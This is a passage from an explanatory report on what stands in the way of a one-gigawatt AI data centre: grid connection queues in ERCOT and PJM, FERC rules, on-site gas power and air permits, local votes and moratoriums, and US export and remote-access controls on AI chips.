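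Speculative requests also delay serious ones. When ERCOT studied projects one at a time, a new application nearby could make a finished study outdated. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, calls this a "never-ending re-study loop" in KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026). In June the state commission approved a different method, which ERCOT (2026) calls Batch Zero. It puts qualifying projects of 75 megawatts or more into one study and divides the available grid capacity among them. ERCOT expects to publish the resulting transmission plan in autumn 2027.

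In September ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the totals:

| Category | Projects | Gigawatts | Average size (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load: mature projects that get their full request | 204 | 66.4 | 325 |
| Studied load: ERCOT will work out how much the grid can serve | 158 | 127.9 | 809 |
| Excluded: must wait for a later batch | 373 | 302.2 | 810 |

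The mature projects are much smaller on average, which fits the suspicion that developers inflate their early requests. But the first two categories still total 194 gigawatts, more than twice the record peak. In its June report, ERCOT (2026) had expected roughly 100 gigawatts or more to qualify.

By March ERCOT had approved 9.0 gigawatts of large loads to energise and observed 3.9 gigawatts in operation, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tally of ERCOT's slides. That is less than 1 per cent of the requests, but most of the applications are recent and many projects don't plan to open for years, so it isn't a success rate.

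### What the Texas pause covers

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in ERCOT's connection process. In his letter, Abbott (2026) told regulators to finish it "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward". He ordered the audit partly because companies had ignored a state survey of their water and power use. McEntush reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered as of June.

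ERCOT applied the order more narrowly than its wording suggests, as its presentation of 20 August shows.

| Project | Effect of the grid pause |
|---|---|
| Data centre or cryptocurrency mine of 75 megawatts or more, not yet energised | ERCOT withholds approval to energise |
| Data centre or cryptocurrency mine of 25 to 75 megawatts | May still connect through its utility, but ERCOT asks it for information |
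| Factory or other large user | ERCOT may still approve it |

The order may also not apply to developers in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area, or to those with no grid connection. The pause immediately held up 17 projects that had finished every other ERCOT step. Together, they would reach a peak demand of 6,608 megawatts over five years.

ERCOT also delayed the final sorting for Batch Zero to check whether projects were real. Depending on the project's category, a developer may have to show that it controls the land, has ordered equipment with long delivery times, and has a customer and a building contractor. ERCOT may inspect sites due to start receiving power before April 2027.

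The halt to environmental permits that Abbott had ordered on 21 September ended in mid-November, but the separate grid pause did not. Reports in November that Texas had lifted its freeze confused the two. The National Law Review found no notice lifting the grid pause as of 28 November. By 3 December, 95 per cent of the projects in the audit had answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), but ERCOT was still completing the audit. It is due to file its reports by 10 December, and the state commission is due to discuss them on 17 December.

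Texas data centres may face another obstacle after the audit. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

### PJM's shortage of power stations

PJM has a shortage of generating capacity as well as slow connections. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centres to account for 30 gigawatts of that growth, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

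PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year, then reached a temporary cap in the next two auctions, at $329 and $333. At $333, the campus would pay about $122 million a year for one gigawatt, which is small compared with what the site could earn. A household that draws three kilowatts at the peak would pay about $365 a year, up from $32, if its supplier passed on the full cost. These prices are therefore unlikely to discourage data centres much, though households will notice them.

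They have also not attracted enough power stations. The July 2026 auction for 2028–29 left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. The requirement includes a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so missing it makes blackouts more likely but not certain.

PJM planned a special purchase of up to this amount of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of at most $555 per megawatt per day. It would cost at most about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. In September FERC accepted much of the design but suspended the purchase until the end of February 2027, mainly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost among local areas. The new plants would have until 2032–33 to open, years after the shortage begins.

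PJM also wanted new data centres either to bring enough generation to match their demand or to accept losing power first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of this plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM may keep a register of large users, but it can't cut them off before homes and hospitals. FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). But he wants the rules to come from state regulators, of which PJM's region has more than a dozen.

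### FERC's rules for large users

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users. FERC chose a regional approach. On 18 June 2026 it ordered PJM and five other grid operators either to defend their existing rules or to propose new ones. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) lists the issues:

- clear procedures for applications and studies
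- protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades
- rules for data centres beside power stations
- services for users that can cut their demand
- joint studies of large users and the generators that serve them

States keep control of retail service and where data centres can go. The law firm Willkie thinks separate orders will lead to less litigation than a single rule (*FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads*, 2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency will impose its own solutions if grid operators don't solve the problems (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

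The operators have since filed their proposals, and FERC must now decide whether to accept them. PJM proposes to study new users of 50 megawatts or more together with new generators, in a 12-month process. It expects to open applications in late November 2027, so a developer who applied then could expect a completed study around the end of 2028. PJM would also offer a "non-firm" service, which gives a user access to the grid only when it has spare capacity.

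Ireland has a single national regulator and has set stricter conditions. Data centres used about 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator had in effect refused new ones around Dublin. A policy of December 2025 allowed connections again. New data centres must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, to match their demand, and must eventually cover at least 80 per cent of their annual use with additional Irish renewable power. This resembles the choice that PJM wanted to give its users, but Ireland had no division between federal and state authority to overcome. Even so, the Dublin area went years with hardly any new connections before the country settled on these terms.

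### Who pays for the upgrades

A developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its own site, such as the substation and the line to it. The cost of a new regional line is harder to divide, because the line may also make the supply to existing customers more reliable. Utilities generally recover that cost from everyone on the network. McEntush notes that the Texas deposit typically doesn't cover it.

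The method of dividing transmission costs matters too. Texas has charged large users according to their demand during the summer peaks, so a data centre that shut down on the hottest afternoons could avoid much of its share. In July regulators proposed counting the peaks of all 12 months and charging large users as if they ran at full capacity.

A special tariff can protect other customers if a data centre uses less power than planned. Many of these tariffs set a minimum payment. If a customer has contracted for *K* megawatts and actually draws *D*, the utility bills it for

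max(*D*, *mK*)

where *m* is the minimum share. The utility AEP Ohio introduced such a tariff in 2025, with *m* at 0.85 and terms of up to 12 years, including a period for the site to grow. A campus that contracted for 1,000 megawatts and used 300 would pay for 850. At an illustrative price of $10 per kilowatt per month, it would owe $102 million a year, or about $1.2 billion over 12 years if the full minimum applied throughout.

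That is a much larger commitment than the $10 million that a failed Texas project forfeits. Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the tariff was introduced. Some serious developers may have gone to other states, but a fall of more than half suggests that many applicants were never sure they would need the power. Texas is considering a standard contract with its own minimum billing, and the state commission is taking comments until 14 December.

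### What has happened to household bills

Arshad describes a *Nature Energy* study of four grids by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University. They estimate that data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38 per cent, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. They also estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17 per cent around Dallas–Fort Worth. Both areas have many data centres, and the effect elsewhere was smaller. Wholesale power makes up about 30 to 50 per cent of a household bill, so a 17 per cent rise would add roughly 5 to 8 per cent to the bill if suppliers passed it all on.

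Existing and expected data centres accounted for $23.1 billion, almost half, of what three capacity auctions cost customers, according to PJM's independent market monitor.

New demand can also lower bills by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But most of that period came before the jump in PJM's prices, and growth is much cheaper when a grid has spare capacity. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the effect on bills of adding a gigawatt to a grid that is already short of power stations.

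### Could flexible data centres connect sooner?

If the grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year, a data centre that switches off in those hours might not need to wait for new power stations. The best-known evidence is *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They added a constant new demand to nine years of demand data for 22 American grid areas. Whenever the total would have gone above an area's past seasonal peak, they cut the new demand by the excess.

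The 22 areas could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users went without 0.25 per cent of their electricity each year, or 126 gigawatts if they went without 1 per cent. For one data centre, 0.25 per cent equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year, though the simulation used partial cuts spread over about 85 hours.

This would be a very good deal for the developer. Losing 0.25 per cent of a year's output would cost it less than one day's revenue, while new power stations can take years to build. The engineering also looks feasible. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 GPUs by 25 per cent for three hours, although a campus of 256,000 GPUs would be a thousand times larger.

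The study didn't model transmission lines, so it can't show whether a particular campus has a line or a substation with room. It also assumed that existing power stations could meet every area's past peak, which may be optimistic in PJM. The first data centres to connect would use up the spare room. At cuts of 0.5 per cent, the study found room for 18 gigawatts in PJM, compared with 30 gigawatts of forecast data-centre growth. In ERCOT it found room for 10 gigawatts, less than a sixth of the base load in Batch Zero.

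Regulators have begun to accept the idea. In May the Texas commission approved a 760-megawatt CyrusOne campus beside a gas plant, on condition that it can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT. Batch Zero has a route for users who let ERCOT reduce their demand when local lines are full. These users still have to go through the joint study, and the August pause covers their data centres too. With flexible demand, the campus could avoid waiting for new power stations, but it would still need a line, a substation and permission to energise. It would also have to idle expensive chips during each cut unless it had its own generators or batteries.

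## Generating power on site and gaining local approval

If the utility can't connect the one-gigawatt campus for years, the developer can build a power station beside it. The industry calls this plant "behind the meter" because its electricity reaches the data centre without passing through the meter where the public grid begins. The developer needs generators, gas and an air permit, and local officials still have to approve the buildings.

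### What a developer can install

A utility building a gas plant would normally choose turbines of about 400 megawatts, which use fuel most efficiently but take years to arrive. Data-centre developers mostly buy smaller machines. Turbines derived from aircraft engines produce roughly 30 to 115 megawatts each, and gas engines, which have pistons, produce 0.5 to 20. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Most of the delivery times and prices below come from Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the data company Cleanview.

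| Option | Delivery | Indicative cost | Main approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines on trailers | 14 days to install, according to GE Vernova | often leased | air permit, though some states exempt temporary units |
| Turbines derived from aircraft engines | about 13 months for Crusoe's first ten at Abilene | $1 billion per gigawatt for a new design from Boom Supersonic, before installation | air permit |
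| Gas engines | 8 to 19 months after one large order | about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power for a typical complete plant | air permit |
| Fuel cells | within the year, in one deal signed in May 2026 | up to about $1 billion a year per gigawatt in service fees | usually a simpler air permit |
| Large turbines | 2030 or later, plus one to two years to install | 10 to 20 per cent more than a year ago | air permit, often with a full federal review |
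| Batteries | xAI had 324 megawatts within about a year | about $430 million in sales to xAI | local building and fire approval |
| A site beside an existing power plant | no wait for generators | the price of the power, plus any grid charges | the federal or state electricity regulator |

The $5 billion estimate comes from *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). For a campus with one gigawatt of facility power, this is about $4 billion, or roughly a tenth of the total cost. Thomas estimates that AI data centres earn $10–12 billion in rent per gigawatt a year, so developers will accept expensive or inefficient generators if they can open sooner.

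The plant must be able to generate more power than the campus uses, because machines break down and need servicing. OpenAI's off-grid site in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.58 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. Even after adding Epoch AI's allowance for cooling to the site's needs, that is 30 to 50 per cent more capacity than it requires.

Batteries can respond in milliseconds when the chips' demand changes, though they generate no electricity. Holbrook and colleagues describe how demand at xAI's Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which strained the turbines' shafts. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb the swings.

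The campus also needs a reliable supply of gas. One Texas developer has contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 megawatts of engines, so a gigawatt would take roughly 200 million. A nearby pipeline may have no spare capacity, and a new one may open late. The pipeline for Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico, missed its August 2026 opening date, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect gas there before April 2027.

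### The queue for turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries control about 80 per cent of the market for the largest turbines. GE Vernova is already selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects to have at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027, which would sell out production through 2032. The 150 gigawatts equal five years of output at the rate of 30 gigawatts a year that the company plans to reach by 2030.

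In February, Reuters columnist Bousso (2026) reported that Siemens Energy was also sold out for years ahead and that Mitsubishi Power, part of the same group as Mitsubishi Heavy, couldn't meet demand. A developer who chooses large turbines to avoid the grid queue may therefore wait just as long for the turbines.

Some buyers have ordered turbines without having a site for them. One buyer of a resold delivery slot paid 16 per cent more than the original price, or 46 per cent more with all costs included. Even so, a turbine order requires much more money than a place in the Texas grid queue. GE Vernova has collected over half the price of almost eight gigawatts of equipment for SoftBank's Ohio site, although most shipments won't begin until 2028 or 2029. Strazik said the project was moving forward, which makes Musk's claim that SoftBank was defaulting on turbine orders less likely to be true,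 at least for orders from this supplier.

Engines are easier to get because utilities rarely want them and more companies make them. But demand is catching up with the supply of alternatives too. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells, makes about one gigawatt a year and hopes to reach two by the end of 2026, while Project Jupiter alone would need 2.45 gigawatts. On-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, and a contractor told Construction Dive (2026) that electrical equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more.

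### How much of this capacity is real

In February 2026, Cleanview counted 46 data centres planning 56 gigawatts of on-site power. By mid-year it had counted 59 planning about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of all planned American data-centre capacity.

| Status of the on-site power plant | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 |
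| Operating | 4 | 2.0 |

Only the last two rows are good evidence of future compute. Holbrook and colleagues found that a 560-megawatt fuel-cell project in Texas got its air permit in under four weeks for a $900 fee. A permit this easy to get doesn't show that the developer has a tenant or any equipment. Thomas expects about 3 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending largely on permits.

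In March, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 114 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power worldwide, with two gigawatts running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders. These are better evidence than announcements, but some of the machines will be spares and others may never be installed.

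Most developers who generate power on site intend to connect to the grid eventually. McEntush writes that the developers of every site he knows of plan to do so as soon as they can, mainly because on-site power almost always costs more than grid power. Many of the generators would then become backup.

### Air permits and xAI's turbines

American regulators assess a plant by its potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would release if it ran at full power all year. For nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, this is

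*E* = *P* × 8,760 × *e*

where *P* is the plant's power in kilowatts, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and *e* is the emissions per kilowatt-hour. At 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour, a rate that assumes pollution controls, one gigawatt would emit about 966 US tons a year. The usual threshold for a full federal review of a simple gas-turbine plant is 250 tons, which it would reach at 259 megawatts. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails the ozone standard, the threshold is 25 tons.

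A full review can add years, because it involves modelling the effect on local air, fitting the best available controls and taking public comments. Developers can avoid it by accepting a legal cap on their emissions, as Project Jupiter tried to do. One of its two planned gas plants could have emitted 521 tons, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. New Mexico's regulator thought a limit so close to the threshold would be impossible to enforce, so the developer lowered its request to 245. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons. The state's Supreme Court suspended the new permit proceeding in August.

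xAI installed its turbines first. It brought mobile gas generators to Colossus 1 in Memphis in June 2024 and powered its first chips there by early September. Shelby County granted an air permit for turbines at the site only in July 2025. For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis but the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were "temporary".

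In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that a federal emission standard covers turbines of this size, even if they are portable. In March, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts, while opponents challenged the earlier exemption in federal court. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports 59 unpermitted turbines at Colossus 2. That may be a mix-up, since Cleanview's satellite images showed nearly 60 across both sites, some of them with permits. Either way, xAI had hundreds of megawatts running, and neighbours were breathing the exhaust, before regulators decided whether to allow the turbines.

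### Sites beside existing power plants

A developer can also build the campus next to an existing power plant. This avoids the wait for generators, but it may take electricity away from other customers.

In 2024 Amazon bought a data-centre campus beside Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $650 million. An existing agreement let Talen supply 300 megawatts directly to the campus, and PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480. The utilities Exelon and AEP objected that the campus would still depend on the grid and could shift up to $140 million a year of transmission costs to other customers.

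FERC rejected the change in November 2024 by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM hadn't justified departing from its standard contract, but did not ban such sites. After this refusal, Talen and Amazon agreed in June 2025 on a larger deal for up to 1,920 megawatts delivered over the grid, four times as much as under the rejected change. Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer, as McEntush notes.

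At CyrusOne's 760-megawatt campus in Freestone County, Texas, the main concern was reliability. The campus will draw on Constellation's 1,099-megawatt gas plant, and its full use would leave only 339 megawatts for everyone else. Texas law requires a review when a data centre takes power in this way from a plant that already served the grid. The 30-minute condition that the state commission set in May also applies to the plant, which must return its full output to the grid when the campus cuts its use or switches to backup.

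The condition protects other customers in an emergency. At other times, they would still lose the 760 megawatts, which could raise prices. The developer has to pay for enough backup power or accept that the whole campus may have to stop.

### What local and state governments can refuse

Cities and counties use zoning to control what owners may build in each district. A data centre often needs a rezoning or a special permit, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions on noise, water and building size. On-site generators can make approval harder. Some residents of Sterling, Virginia, live a few hundred feet from turbines that sound to them like jet engines, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

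Local governments can also withhold tax relief, which makes a project more expensive without forbidding it. Doña Ana County in New Mexico gave Project Jupiter a 30-year property-tax abatement, but in Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 per cent of voters wanted a say over large tax-increment districts, which use a development's future property taxes to pay for its roads and pipes (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)).

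States decide how far these local powers extend. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year ban on rural data centres but withdrew it after a developer sued, as TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports. A 2025 Ohio law allows on-site power plants to be approved in 45 days without a public hearing. State law may also protect a project from a ban passed after it received its approvals.

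A moratorium temporarily stops new approvals. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Most supporters worry about electricity bills, water and noise, though some want a pause because of the risks of AI itself.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large projects. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 votes that favoured limits, people presumably rejected something a developer wanted, such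 as a rezoning. Other trackers list up to 47 measures, probably because they define a data-centre measure differently.

Many of the measures cap a site's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what the campus needs. Others impose pauses as short as 180 days or require voters to approve large projects, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78 per cent of voters backed a 25-megawatt cap, which blocked a $2 billion Amazon site due to start construction in 2028 (Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*).

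About 77 per cent of voters supported restrictions, but they cast only about 266,000 votes, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. More than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions, so opponents in these places had already organised. National polls show a smaller majority. Six in ten adults told the Pew Research Center they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

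The elections for governor could matter more than the local measures. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supported a statewide moratorium, as did Gina Hinojosa in Texas, which has already paused large grid connections. Texas has the most planned on-site power of any state, and Ohio has the most under construction. Developers chose both states partly because approval was easy. A lasting statewide ban would probably need the legislature's support, so neither proposal is certain to become law.

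### How many projects opposition has stopped

The most widely quoted count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that tracks publicly reported disputes. It found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 and 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second.

These totals combine cancelled projects with ones that may open only a few months late, and a project held up in both quarters may be counted twice. The $198 billion represents about 7 gigawatts at Epoch AI's prices if it includes chips, but could represent as much as 21 gigawatts if it covers only buildings and their equipment. Cleanview's figures imply roughly 350 gigawatts of planned American capacity, so the affected share would be about 2 to 6 per cent.

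The research firm Sightline Climate predicted in February that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centres due in 2026 would be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Sightline blamed power and equipment shortages as well as opposition, so its estimate doesn't show how much local refusals contributed.

### Whether refusals reduce compute or move it

A developer refused in one county can try another, and many already have several sites in mind. Planned American data-centre projects rose by 203 per cent between March and August 2026, according to Construction Dive. The same data show operating sites more than doubling in those five months, probably because the tracker found more existing sites, so some of the rise in planned projects may also reflect better tracking. Still, the increase suggests that developers weren't running out of places to propose.

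Moving still takes time, because the developer has to start again with land, permits and a power supply. That delay can reduce the world's total compute when there aren't enough powered buildings, because chips then sit in storage. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said this could happen to his company because it lacked finished buildings to plug chips into. If chips are scarce instead, and another building has power, the racks can go there.

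The refusals so far have probably delayed and moved more compute than they have prevented. Most came from single towns, and developers could still build elsewhere in the same state. Long moratoria in both Texas and Ohio would be much harder to avoid, especially for projects that need on-site gas generation.

Some developers could go abroad, although Ireland and Chile have also refused data centres or made developers change their plans. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but this was before most of the American refusals, so the project isn't evidence that local opposition drove them abroad. A developer who moves American accelerators to the Gulf also needs an export licence from the US government.

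## Obtaining a licence to export or rent out chips

If the developer builds the one-gigawatt campus in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, it may need a chip export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Since 19 November 2026 it may also need a licence to rent even a tiny part of a foreign campus to a Chinese company.

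### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The bureau's regulations cover AI accelerators above a certain speed. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

An Nvidia H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for a chip with high performance for its area.

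TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule brings the chip under American law. The rule covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC uses American machines and chip designers use American software, so nearly every advanced accelerator is covered. The chip also stays under American control after a manufacturer puts it into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

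Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the customer and the intended use. Sales to China need one, and so do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The requirement for subsidiaries dates from 17 November 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that it still applies. Lawyers had been unsure because the bureau had moved the requirement into a wider rule and then declined to enforce that rule.

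An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if exports to the buyer's country would not otherwise need one. The Entity List names companies and other organisations that the American government considers a security or foreign-policy risk, and exporters generally need a licence to supply them. Another rule would extend the list to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) explains that, under the combined rules, a foreign chip made with American equipment would need a licence if its buyer were such a firm.

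### From October 2022 to the H200

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send the fastest AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. A year later the bureau replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

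Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. At its density, a chip needed a licence from 2,400.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of chips many of them could buy. It also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

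The new administration changed its mind about sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25 per cent.

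The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Rubin's TPP is far above the limit, and its memory bandwidth is more than three times the limit.

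According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips, the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. American customers now mostly want newer chips, so the H200 ceiling is probably no longer rising much.

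### Renting compute to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an accelerator could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. It refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in such documents.

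An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, even a close ally.

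The rule also applies to chips already installed. Suppose a Malaysian operator installed 10,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers and now wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. Nobody ships anything, but the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator needs a licence regardless of who originally exported the chips.

Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit if the sites share workloads as a single system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the limit also covers compute for a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Exporters must therefore ask a data centre how it checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use.

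Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau doesn't say which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence.

Compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, is exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. Katten found a contradiction in the rule's introduction, where one passage would require a licence even for recommender systems after 90 days.

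The bureau also claims that an older control has always required a licence when a Chinese company is the buyer or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. It advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable.

The two tests can give different results. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the company receives about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but uses 60 per cent of the site. A tenant that rents 2,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s uses only 2 per cent of the site but receives 31.7 million TPP.

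### How many chips fit under the limit

Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s without a licence. This agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. For newer chips, the number allowed is much lower.

| Accelerator | Eight-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Most chips without a licence |
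|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 85 |

The Rubin row uses Nvidia's peak training speed of 1,260 petaFLOP for a rack of 72 GPUs. At that speed, one rack has a TPP of 10.08 million, which is below the limit, but two racks together exceed it. Nvidia also advertises 3,600 petaFLOP per rack for inference with four-bit numbers. If the bureau used that figure, one rack would have a TPP of 14.4 million and exceed the limit.

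At Bernstein's estimate of 256,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, the whole campus would have a TPP of about 36 billion, almost 3,000 times the limit. The 85 GPUs would need about a third of a megawatt.

This is a low limit for training. Twelve million TPP is 1.5 exaFLOP per second at eight bits, whichever chips are used. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than two years, and Grok 4's would take more than ten. Real runs would take even longer. A company could rent just under the limit at many separate sites, but if it connected them to train one model, the sites would probably count as linked.

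Inference is easier than training to spread across sites, because each site can answer different users. At about 10¹⁴ operations per chatbot reply, chips totalling 12 million TPP could in theory produce 15,000 replies a second, and even a tenth of that would support a substantial service.

WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is loose, since that allowance covered a customer's purchases over a year, while the new limit covers the compute a data centre provides.

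### Five new countries and the United Arab Emirates

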